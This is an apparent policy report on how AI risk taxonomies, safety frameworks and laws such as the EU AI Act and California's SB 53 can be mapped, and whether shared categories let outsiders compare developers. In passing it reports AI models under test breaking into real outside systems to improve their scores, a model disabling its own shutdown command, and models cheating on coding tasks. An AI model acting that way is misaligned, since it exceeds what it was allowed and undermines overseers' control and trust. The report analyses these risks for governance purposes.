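# Mapping AI risk categories to laws and safety frameworks, and whether shared categories make developers comparable

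## Risk categories and the documents that use them

Companies that build advanced AI models, specialists who test them and legislators who regulate them all sort the models' dangers into risk categories. A risk category is a named group of possible harms, or of capabilities or events that lead to them, that a document treats together. Common examples are cyber offence, CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), the automation of AI research, and loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

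Company policies, test reports and statutes use the same few names for risk categories. This makes it easy to draw up a mapping, a table that shows how each category in one document relates to the categories in another. It is harder to determine whether a mapping lets an outsider compare developers, because that depends on assumptions about definitions, thresholds, tests and reporting that are easy to leave unstated.

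### The basic terms

Harm is damage to people, property or society. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A capability is a task that a model can perform, together with how well it performs that task under particular conditions. The risk from a capability also depends on who has access to the model and how much damage they could do. For example, a model that finds flaws in software is useful both to people who repair software and to people who want to break into it. Risk depends on uplift as well, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of success at a harmful task compared with a stated baseline, such as an ordinary internet search.

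A safeguard is a measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a nerve agent or an identity check on customers. How much a safeguard achieves depends on the release condition, meaning how the developer makes the model available: to its own staff only, to vetted customers, to the public, or as open weights, which anyone can download. A developer can tighten a filter on its own servers but not on copies that others have downloaded.

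An evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. A document can report all three kinds of results under one heading. For example, a chapter called "cyber" might include both a model's score on a hacking exercise, which is evidence of danger, and the number of hours a tester needs to get past the model's refusals, which is evidence of protection.

A threshold is the level of capability or expected harm at which a safety policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. Developers often define their thresholds as capabilities, such as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that many company policies do not link the capability to its effect in the world. In those cases, the developer's response to the capability, such as restricting access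 or delaying a release, is the only indication of how much risk it will accept.

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, defines frontier AI by capability, sets no figure for model size or computing power, and notes that the boundary moves. This is a sensible description, but legislators need a threshold that lets companies tell in advance whether a duty applies to them.

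### Four kinds of document

Technical assessments describe a particular model. The usual form is the system card (some developers say "model card"), which a developer publishes with a new model. It contains the results of pre-release tests, basic facts about how the developer trained the model, and the model's known limitations. Outside testers sometimes publish their own reports. Assessments use risk categories mostly as headings that help readers find particular tests, such as those for biology.

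Laws create duties that a public authority can enforce. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both place duties on developers of the most capable models, and in such laws a risk category defines what a duty covers. SB 53 leaves much of the substance to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that under this approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies then check the claims. Officials who work this way will read a lot of material organized by the companies' own categories.

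Voluntary commitments are public promises that no law compels. The most detailed are safety frameworks, which are developers' published documents on how they identify, test for and limit severe risks from their models. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Other commitments are far shorter, such as the four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House in September 2026. It covers internal controls and independent audits, but Duball (2026) reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The distinction between voluntary commitments and law is also becoming less clear, since some laws now require safety frameworks, and providers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show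 that they comply with a binding law.

Internal development targets are measurable safety goals that a developer sets for its own models or safeguards, often with a date. For example, a team might aim to halve the rate at which a model cheats on coding tasks before the next release. These targets guide engineering work, and outsiders usually learn of them only if the developer chooses to disclose them. Some published aims are looser. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposes structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about the risk. OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star", so it is not yet a measurable target. The company has been more concrete about disclosure,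 publishing *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (2026) with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

### Who wants to compare developers

Governments that regulate early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting leaves people exposed. Ziosi and colleagues present SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime, and they expect many governments to want confidence, before allowing a model's deployment, that developers have tested it properly. Evidence from several companies is of limited use if officials cannot tell whether the companies are describing the same thing. According to Bengio and colleagues, policymakers also have little access to information about how developers test for emerging risks or how well the protections work.

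Few governments could fill that gap alone. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance. They want countries to coordinate evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and open to review, and outsiders can track commitments over time. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, offers to work with developers on shared technical practice that could later inform formal standards, but says it does not want to mandate requirements.

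Customers would like safety evidence that still applies when they change suppliers. A bank, for example, might build a service on one company's model, run it on a second company's servers and switch to a third company the next year. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* (2026) makes roughly this case for the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found and which will write criteria for third parties to use when checking models and applications.

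Researchers and auditors want comparison because their job is to check developers, which they often cannot do at present. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies frequently rely on proprietary internal tests, so it is hard for a third party to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. Some researchers instead compare what developers disclose. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for instance, scores the company item by item and gives it a zero for not naming its largest sources of public training data.

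Developers have a stake too. One company's caution protects the public less if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without protections, and Anterola and colleagues cite both Anthropic and Google DeepMind as acknowledging this. A careful company is also at a commercial disadvantage when a competitor sets a laxer threshold or one that nobody can check. Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold for all developers, with a shared way of measuring it. Each developer would be free to set a stricter one. OpenAI has similarly asked for common measurements and incident reporting protocols in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (2026). It has an interest in the outcome, since a company that helps design the measurements can influence how well it scores on them.

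### Three meanings of comparison

One way to compare developers is to check whether their frameworks cover the same risks. Bengio and colleagues compiled a table of frameworks in which Nvidia's included unlawful discrimination at scale, while Meta's covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Anyone can find such differences by reading the frameworks, provided the documents use terms in the same way.

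Comparing developers can also mean asking whether they act at the same level of danger. Suppose two companies both list cyber offence as a risk category. One adds safeguards as soon as a model can find serious software flaws unaided, while the other waits until it expects the model to cause severe additional damage. Their coverage is identical, but the second company could release a model to the public that the first would have kept for vetted customers.

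Customers and regulators presumably care most about whether one model, with its safeguards, is safer than another. Policies are weak evidence of that. A company with a strict threshold may run filters that a persistent amateur can defeat, and a company with hardly any policy may have a model that is not capable enough to help anyone build a weapon. When two companies each have a row marked "CBRN", that is evidence about which risks they cover, but it is easily mistaken for evidence that their safety practices are comparable.

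### The argument in five premises

Anterola and colleagues describe that slide from the company's side: a developer can defend the speed of a release by claiming to meet commitments similar to its competitors'. Set out in full, the reasoning behind comparison by shared categories runs like this:

1. A category name covers the same harms wherever it appears.
2. Company categories match legal ones without gaps.
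3. Thresholds inside a category sit at the same level, or a reader can convert one into another.
4. Evaluations filed under a category measure the same thing under the same conditions.
5. What developers report is complete, and outsiders can check it.

Therefore, shared categories let an outsider compare developers.

Different comparisons depend on different premises, so the failure of one premise need not rule out every comparison. Comparing coverage requires premise 1, and also premise 2 if coverage is measured against a statute. Comparing the level at which developers act also requires premise 3. Judging which model is safer requires comparable tests (premise 4) and trustworthy reporting (premise 5), but in principle doesn't require thresholds.

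The argument has some merit. Most frameworks concentrate on CBRN weapons, cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour, and they have similar structures. Anterola and colleagues report that the evaluation group METR reviewed 12 published safety policies and found capability thresholds in nine and accountability mechanisms in all 12. METR added that each policy nonetheless "reflects a distinct approach to AI risk management".

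Documents can use the same name for different risks. In the EU AI Act, "systemic risk" refers to large-scale risks that stem from the most capable general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for the effects of AI changing behaviour, organisations or social structures, with labour market effects as a leading example, and they warn readers about the difference. An AI-assisted cyberattack can count as a systemic risk under the Act, but their report classes it as malicious use.

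OpenAI's own documents give some reason for caution about how well risk categories match the law. Its Preparedness Framework sets out how the company handles the most serious risks, and a separate Frontier Governance Framework applies what OpenAI calls the "relevant parts" of that approach to specific regulatory obligations. A company may keep two documents for reasons unrelated to gaps between categories. But someone had to decide which parts were relevant, and an outsider who wants to rely on the match has to retrace that decision.

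Thresholds can also differ in whether they depend on other developers' models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework in which a model reaches the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. Read literally, that wording means a rival's release of an equally capable model could take the first model out of the critical level, even though the first model had not changed. A rival's release would not affect a threshold that only names a capability, so the same model could meet one threshold and not the other.

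In a post on third-party evaluations, OpenAI observed that testers used to treat many models like chatbots, asking a question and grading the answer. Current models use tools and work through long tasks, so the test set-up can change the result a great deal. OpenAI therefore says an assessment should disclose several details, including which system the testers examined, what tools it had, how they drew out its abilities, what resources they allowed and how they validated the results. Two scores in the "cyber" category are hard to compare without those details.

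The public often lacks details about how frontier models are assessed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that public reporting on third-party audits varies between developers and within the same developer, and that system cards frequently mention outside evaluators only in general terms. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, August 2026) reports that the public also could not read the terms of a new voluntary framework for the government's review of frontier models. Fuller documentation would help, but *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard format for reporting evaluations, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of quality, even though they can document a poor test as completely as a good one.

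## What different taxonomies sort, and what an exact mapping requires

Premise 1 is that a category name covers the same harms wherever it appears. Whether that is true depends on the taxonomies the name comes from. A taxonomy is an ordered set of risk categories with a stated rule for what belongs in each, and people who write taxonomies choose different rules.

Suppose an employer trains a hiring model on old personnel files. The model scores women lower, qualified women are turned down for jobs, and the employer breaks a law against discrimination. Someone sorting risks by cause would file this case under flawed training data. Someone sorting by harm would file it under discrimination, and someone sorting by use would file it under employment. A lawyer might file it under the duty the employer breached. Each is correct, but the categories don't match one to one, because flawed data causes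 many other problems and discrimination has many other causes.

### What the main taxonomies sort

The largest collection is the MIT AI Risk Repository. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) reports that it holds 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. The repository's causal taxonomy sorts these risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether the cause is intentional, and whether they arise before or after deployment. Its domain taxonomy divides the same risks into seven subject areas with subdomains.

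The repository probably contains far fewer than 1,725 distinct risks. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, note that the compilers kept the wording of their sources, so one risk can appear several times. The repository also gives equal rank to "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and a lack of diversity in development teams, although the second is a harm and the third is one of its possible causes. This is reasonable in a catalogue of other people's work, but it makes the repository awkward for assessing companies, because a company could address one discrimination problem and tick three entries.

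The AIR 2024 taxonomy is based on existing rules. Its creators extracted risks by hand from 8 government documents from the EU, the United States and China, and from 16 policies from nine AI companies (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *AIR-BENCH 2024*). They arranged these risks in four tiers of 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories. The top tier consists of system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights risks. This method ties every category to something that a government or company has written down, but a danger that nobody had regulated by 2024 may have no category.

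NIST AI 600-1, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July 2024, lists only 12 categories of risk that generative AI creates or makes worse. The categories are of different kinds. Confabulation, where a model confidently states falsehoods, is a behaviour, while environmental impact is a consequence and intellectual property is an area of law.

Bengio and colleagues use just three groups in the *International AI Safety Report*: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Roughly, malicious use covers cases where a person sets out to do harm, malfunctions are faults in the AI system, and systemic risks are side effects of wide adoption.

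*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, sorts risks by where they originate. Inherent risks come from the technology's models, algorithms, data and computing infrastructure. Application risks come from its use. Derivative risks are wider effects on society, the environment and ethics, including the possibility that AI escapes human control. The framework is guidance rather than law, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in a state broadcaster interview, 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that regulators can measure companies against it.

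TC260 has issued a new version of its framework every year, and the categories have changed. The 2024 version had only inherent and application risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a European briefing on Chinese standards, describes the derivative class as an addition in the second version. In July 2026, Galdon Clavell and colleagues published a table that showed no match between their agentic AI category and the Chinese framework. That entry was out of date two months later, when version 3.0 gave AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement) their own section. A mapping that doesn't name the version of each document may become wrong when one of them is revised, even if it was correct when published.

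### Five possible relations between two categories

In *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) describe NIST's method for relating one document to another. They wrote it for cybersecurity and privacy but expect it to work for other subjects. They criticize many existing mappings for recording only that two items are related. Such a mapping saves readers little more than a search, because they still have to go back to both documents to work out how the items are related.

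The table below gives the method's five relations in plainer words. Most of the examples come from Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems. They mapped their own taxonomy to 18 other frameworks and graded most of the matches by how close they were.

| Relation of A to B | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same | A and B cover the same ground, perhaps in different words | A: leakage of personal information (Eticas). B: the privacy-leak subdomain of the MIT repository |
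| Narrower | B contains all of A and more | A: worse outcomes for protected groups (Eticas). B: harmful bias and homogenization (NIST AI 600-1) |
| Broader | A contains all of B and more | A: leakage of personal information (Eticas). B: confidentiality attacks (EU AI Act, Article 15(5)) |
| Overlapping | Each contains something that the other lacks | A: cybersecurity risks (TC260). B: malicious use (*International AI Safety Report*) |
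| No counterpart | Nothing in B corresponds to A | A: copyright and patent questions (NIST AI 600-1). B: any category in the Eticas taxonomy |

Malicious use and TC260's cybersecurity section partly overlap. Both cover criminals who use AI to break into a company's network. Fraud with a cloned voice is malicious use but falls outside the cybersecurity section. That section does cover an agent that, while doing a legitimate task, attacks a computer system without being told to. This is hard to call malicious use because nobody meant any harm.

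Scarfone and colleagues also ask mappers to give a reason for each relation, which can be similar wording, similar meaning, or similar results when people act on the two categories. The EU AI Act's "systemic risk" and the *International AI Safety Report*'s "systemic risks" match in wording only. Similar results are perhaps the most useful of the three for comparing developers, because similar definitions don't help much if the categories lead to different tests and safeguards.

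Exact matches seem to be more common for narrow categories. Galdon Clavell and colleagues matched leakage of personal information to seven frameworks and called four of the matches exact. The category of worse outcomes for protected groups has ten matches across eight frameworks, none of them exact. The firm's own auditors made these judgments and call them tentative. The firm has a commercial interest in a taxonomy that maps to many frameworks, so the auditors may have overstated the matches, but they had no obvious reason to understate them.

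They write that mapping this one risk "discharges evidence against all seven regimes at the conceptual level", which is a stronger conclusion than the grades allow. It is fair for the exact matches, but the matching provision of the EU AI Act concerns attacks on confidentiality. If a chatbot reveals a customer's address without being attacked, it has leaked personal information, but evidence about such leaks doesn't show that the system resists attacks. The firm has since widened its category to include confidential business data, so even the matches that were exact need to be checked again.

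A firm that starts from its own categories and looks for matches elsewhere will never notice a category it lacks. Galdon Clavell and colleagues therefore also checked in the other direction, starting from the 12 areas of NIST AI 600-1. They found direct coverage of seven, partial coverage of four and a gap at intellectual property. They reported the gap instead of stretching a weak match to fill it, which is more useful to anyone who relies on the mapping.

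#### Why overlap does not carry over

It is tempting to save work by mapping every company to one central document, such as a law, and reading off how the companies relate to each other. That fails for most of the relations in the table. Take three small categories with two events each:

- **A, malicious use:** fraud with a cloned voice; criminals using AI to attack a hospital's network.
- **B, cyber:** criminals using AI to attack a hospital's network; a model under test breaking into an outside company's server.
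- **C, loss of control:** a model under test breaking into an outside company's server; a model disabling its own shutdown command.

Categories A and B both include the attack on the hospital, and B and C both include the break-in during a test. A and C have no events in common, so following the links from A to B to C leads to a category that contains none of the events in A.

Two companies' categories can both fit inside a law's category and still have no risk in common. Suppose one company's "CBRN" category covers only biological weapons and another's covers only chemical and nuclear ones. Both are narrower than a law that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but they don't overlap. Mappings can be reliably combined in two cases. If A equals B, then A stands in the same relation to C as B does. If A lies inside B and B lies inside C, then A lies inside C. Anyone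 comparing two companies through a law therefore needs close to exact matches on both sides, or has to compare the companies directly.

### Whether two readers would draw the same mapping

Someone has to decide which relation holds, and another careful reader might decide differently. The usual check is to have several people, known as coders, classify the same items separately and then measure how often they agree. Raw agreement is misleading, because people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two coders, corrects for this:

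kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders read 100 risk descriptions and decide whether each one belongs under "cyber". They agree on 80, and each answers yes half the time. If they had flipped coins, they would both have said yes to about 25 and both have said no to about 25, so they would have agreed on about 50% by chance. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means the coders achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

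The correction matters most for rare categories. If each coder answers yes to only 10 of the 100 descriptions, chance agreement rises to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 for a shared no, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for a shared yes). The same 80% agreement then gives a kappa of about −0.11, slightly worse than guessing. This could easily happen with "loss of control" in a large collection of AI risks, where most entries concern something else and coders can agree often just by marking what the category excludes.

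The kappa people can reach depends on the question. Zeng and colleagues report 0.86 between an AI grader and human graders who judged whether models had refused risky requests. Sorting legal text is harder, as Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) found in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*. They tried to work out the risks behind the EU AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, a legal class that includes systems for scoring people's credit. The Act doesn't list those risks itself.

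The researchers split Articles 8 to 15 into 111 statements, using the text's numbering and verbs such as "shall". They then dropped the statements that imposed no duty on a company, which left 87 requirements. Four people independently labelled each requirement as addressing an AI-specific risk, calling for a process or calling for documents, and a vote weighted by their confidence decided the final label. Only 27 requirements directly addressed an AI-specific risk, while 40 called for processes and 20 for documents.

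Agreement across the three labels was 0.69 on Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two coders. It was lowest for AI-specific risk, the label the study most depended on. The figure there was 0.61, which counts as "substantial" agreement by a common rule of thumb, but one pair of coders reached only 0.46. For another 17 requirements, at least one coder saw an AI-specific risk but was outvoted. The team had revised its instructions on 21 trial requirements until the coders reached substantial agreement. Those 21 were also among the final 87, which may have raised the final figures slightly.

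All four coders had backgrounds in AI engineering or research and worked at the same institution. Schnitzer and colleagues accept that the coders' agreement shows their reading is consistent, but not that it is right. Lawyers could agree just as well on a different reading.

Two researchers then derived a list of 40 risk sources from the coders' notes, first separately and then by discussion. "Cyber" means something different in this list than in developers' safety frameworks, and no kappa would detect the difference. In the frameworks, the cyber category mainly covers attacks that a model could help someone carry out. The cyber entries that Schnitzer and colleagues drew from Article 15 are attacks on the AI system itself, such as data poisoning, where someone tampers with the data that a model learns from. A model could be well protected against all of these attacks and also be very good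 at breaking into other people's computers.

Another difficulty is that Article 9 obliges companies to identify all known and foreseeable risks of a high-risk system, but none of its 18 requirements names a risk specific to AI. A taxonomy could match all 40 entries on the list and still miss a risk that the Act requires a company to find. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore call their list a minimum. They left the comparison with existing taxonomies to later work, so the list is only one side of a mapping.

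High coverage doesn't show that different teams would sort items the same way. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 safety measures from 13 documents and fitted 815 of them, or 98%, into 23 subcategories. The team had revised the subcategories three times to make room for measures that didn't fit, so high coverage was to be expected. According to the paper, documents also use terms such as "red teaming" for different activities by different people. A mapping that pairs two companies' commitments because both mention "red teaming" can therefore match things that differ, as can one that pairs their risk categories.

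### One event in several categories

In 2026, AI models being tested entered real computer systems outside the test environment. TC260's framework discusses such intrusions directly. The other placements in the table below come from applying each taxonomy's rule to the event.

| Taxonomy | Where the intrusions go | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| MIT repository, causal | Caused by AI; intent open to dispute; before deployment, if the model was unreleased | What the model was trying to do, and when the test took place |
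| MIT repository, domain | AI system safety and failures | No malicious person was involved, although the result resembles a cyberattack |
| AIR 2024 | System and operational risks | The security of computer systems |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Information security | The type of damage |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Malfunctions | Nobody set out to do harm |
| *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* | Inherent risks and application risks, and arguably derivative risks | Whether the reader looks at the model, the attack or the loss of human control |

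The last row is the most informative because the disagreement is within a single document. TC260 describes the intrusions under inherent risks, as a case of models departing from expected behaviour to get better test results, and again under application risks, in a passage on agents that carry out cyberattacks autonomously. Its introduction to the classification lists escape from human control as a derivative risk. All three placements are defensible, and TC260 presumably used the first two because each calls for different countermeasures.

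The row for the causal taxonomy depends on facts that outsiders may not have. A coder would probably record the act as intentional if the model knew it was in someone else's system and carried on to improve its score, but "unintentional" seems to fit better if the model mistook the outside system for part of the exercise. Two coders following the same instructions could disagree just because they had read different accounts of the incident.

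NIST AI 600-1 covers the damage but not really how it came about. Galdon Clavell and colleagues found no match in it for their agentic AI category. The best available label is "Information security", which groups a model that acted on its own with a criminal who asked a model for help. Those cases need different safeguards. Checking customers' identities might stop the criminal, but it would not stop a model that a developer's own staff are testing.

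Qiao and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with their own taxonomy, which sorts incidents by impact into five areas, including misuse and crime, critical systems, and catastrophic and existential risks. They note that a single incident often involves several areas, and they sort it by its primary impact. This rule is workable as long as everyone agrees on which impact was primary.

When developers classify the same kind of incident differently, their incident totals can be misleading to compare. If two companies each have one intrusion of this kind, the first might report it as a cyber incident and the second as a loss-of-control incident. The second would then appear to have the better cyber record and the first the better loss-of-control record, even though both may have reported honestly and in full.

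So premise 1 is false as a general rule. Some pairs of categories cover the same harms, especially narrow ones such as leakage of personal information, but someone has to check each pair. A shared name is the weakest evidence of shared coverage for the broad categories that dominate developers' frameworks. Coverage can still be compared at a finer level, for example by asking whether each company considers intrusions by its own models during testing, whatever heading it files them under.

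### Mapping general standards and laws

The taxonomies above all list risks, but much of what companies have to map is procedure. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares three documents that companies often try to satisfy together. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, and outside bodies can certify that a company meets it. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance on identifying, measuring and managing risks. The EU AI Act is binding law.

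Dhiman finds that ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the Act all require or recommend documentation, human oversight, attention to suppliers, and risk management throughout a system's life. A company can therefore keep one set of records and use much of it for all three. But ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation, the NIST framework covers the process of managing risk, and the Act covers particular AI systems according to their purpose. One control in the ISO standard may contribute to several duties in the Act, and one duty may need several controls.

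The same system can also be rated differently under different documents. A bank's credit-scoring model is high-risk under the Act because credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The bank could follow the NIST framework, measure the model's effects carefully and conclude that little risk remains. Neither result overrides the other, and Dhiman recommends recording both instead of averaging them. Dhiman also warns against treating an ISO certificate as proof of compliance with the Act, a mistake readers could easily make when a table has ticks in both columns.

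Scarfone and colleagues offer a better label for such cases than "same" or "overlapping". They say one item can *support* another, as one possible way to achieve it, a necessary part of it, or a step that has to come first. For example, an organisation-wide policy on human oversight supports the Act's duty to let people stop a particular system. The policy isn't a narrower version of that duty, and a company could have it without building a way to stop the system. They also warn against assuming that A supports B in the same way that B supports C.

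Dhiman's mapping is one person's reading of the documents, with two worked examples and no independent coders. Dhiman describes it as conceptual and hasn't yet tested it in the field. The broad differences between the documents are easy to confirm by reading them, but the detailed table, which divides their content into eight areas, is a proposal that someone else should try to reproduce.

To put these relations into a form that software can process, Golpayegani and colleagues built the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), a formal scheme for describing how someone uses an AI system and what risks follow. A companion, the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR), supplies the terms, taken from the EU AI Act and ISO standards. The team revised the work through seven versions of the Act, from the first proposal in 2021 to the final text in 2024. They then added both to the Data Privacy Vocabulary, a set of terms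 maintained by a community group at the web standards body W3C.

If a record has separate fields for what caused an event, what the model did and who suffered, an intrusion doesn't have to go under either "cyber" or "malfunction", and a regulator could search by any field. Stable identifiers also make it easier to see which links need checking when a document changes. Most taxonomies currently exist only as text in research papers, and the MIT repository is a spreadsheet.

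Software can't tell whether a match marked as exact really is exact. The W3C group adopted AIRO and VAIR by consensus, which tests whether members accept a definition, but not whether they would apply it in the same way to a new case. Independent coding would test that. Golpayegani and colleagues cover AI systems but leave out general-purpose models, because the Act has a different risk management process for those. Schnitzer and colleagues also cover only the requirements for high-risk systems. Neither project therefore covers the part of the Act on systemic risk from the most capable models, which matters most for comparing frontier developers.

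## How laws define severe AI risks

Whether Premise 2 holds, that company categories match legal ones without gaps, depends on what the legal categories contain. The four most important laws for frontier developers are the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The three American laws define severe risk in almost the same words. The EU definition differs enough that a company could cover everything in the American one and still miss part of the European one.

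### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

Article 3(65) of the AI Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the models.

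The definition is relative and contains no list of events, number of deaths or sum of money. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that the Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the best models improve. To make this more predictable, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

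CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, summarises the four duties that Article 55(1) gives providers of these models. Providers must evaluate their models to identify and reduce systemic risks, assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models physically and digitally secure. The duty to assess and mitigate matters most for risk categories, but the article doesn't specify which risks to examine first or how low a risk has to be.

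### Finding risks under the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice's safety and security chapter fills in much of the detail. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a provider that signs the Code starts with an open search for risks that could arise. It draws on general research, incident reports, knowledge of its own model, and guidance from the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. It then considers the model's characteristics and the possible sources of risk, and decides which of the listed risks are systemic. CSET notes that this means looking beyond capabilities, for example at a model's tendency to make things up or at how much human oversight it has.

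Signatories must also assess the four risks specified in Appendix 1 of the Code, even if their open search does not identify them: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. For every systemic risk, specified or not, they write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate probability and severity, and compare the result with limits they set in advance.

Besides the four specified risks, the Code includes an open search for other systemic risks. The Center for Data Innovation leaves out this search when it describes the Code, in shorthand, as narrowing systemic risk to those four. Two careful providers can both follow the Code and reach different answers in the open search. For example, one might decide that a chatbot popular with lonely teenagers poses a systemic risk to public health, while a rival with a similar chatbot decides that it doesn't. Anyone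 mapping the categories can therefore assume that signatories assess the four specified risks, but needs to check each company for any others.

CSET reported in July 2025 that OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic supported the Code and that Meta had said it would not sign. The Commission's first list of signatories, published that August, included those four, Amazon and Microsoft. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta has the same legal duties as the signatories but can organise its evidence under different headings.

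Under the Act's timetable, enforcement for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. As of December 2026, the Commission, through the AI Office, can request information, demand access to a model and order a recall. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, so for now the AI Office has more power over newer models.

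### Catastrophic risk in California's SB 53

California's legislators wrote a much more specific definition. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a public collection of AI laws, sets out conditions that a risk has to meet all at once:

1. The risk is "foreseeable and material".
2. A frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm.
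3. The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
4. The harm arises from a single incident.
5. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon; or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

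On a plain reading, the part of SB 53's definition about cyberattacks excludes attacks in which people oversee the model. If a criminal gang uses a model to write malware and then directs the attack, the attack falls outside the definition even if it shuts down hospitals across a country. The cyber category in developers' safety frameworks is broader and mainly concerns help for human attackers. A company that assesses cyber risk only as far as SB 53 requires could therefore leave out most of what its competitors test for.

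The CBRN condition is similarly complicated because SB 53 doesn't define "expert-level assistance". A company that sets its threshold at meaningful help to a novice may act well before a model provides expert-level assistance. A developer could meet the legal definition with a stricter or looser threshold, depending on how a court reads the phrase.

The list does avoid one problem from the previous section, where the same intrusion could count as either a cyber incident or a loss of control. An unsupervised model that breaks into an outside company's server might fit either description in SB 53, but it only needs to fit one, so nobody has to choose between the labels to decide whether the law applies.

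The single-incident condition leaves out harm that builds up slowly. If a model ran 100,000 separate frauds of $20,000 each, the total loss would be $2 billion, but a developer could argue that no single incident came close to the limit. A prosecutor might reply that one model running one scheme is one incident. SB 53 doesn't define "incident", so the answer could depend on how the frauds were connected.

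SB 53 excludes some risks that would otherwise count. One exclusion covers information that people can already find, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). It therefore covers a recipe printed in a library book, but not one whose only other source is a competitor's chatbot. Some companies' thresholds instead depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a rival's release could lower a model's rating. It is unclear how far SB 53's exclusion applies when a model helps someone fix a failed experiment, since that help may not exist in any book.

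SB 53 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of shares doesn't count as property damage. If an AI-run attack destroyed $300 million of equipment and the victim's market value then fell by $5 billion, the damage under SB 53 would still be $300 million.

These limits came from bargaining as well as risk analysis. An earlier draft set the limit at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An Assembly analysis of a later version describes how legislators merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk" and added the exclusions for public information, share values and federal activity. They also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to cases that actually cause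 harm.

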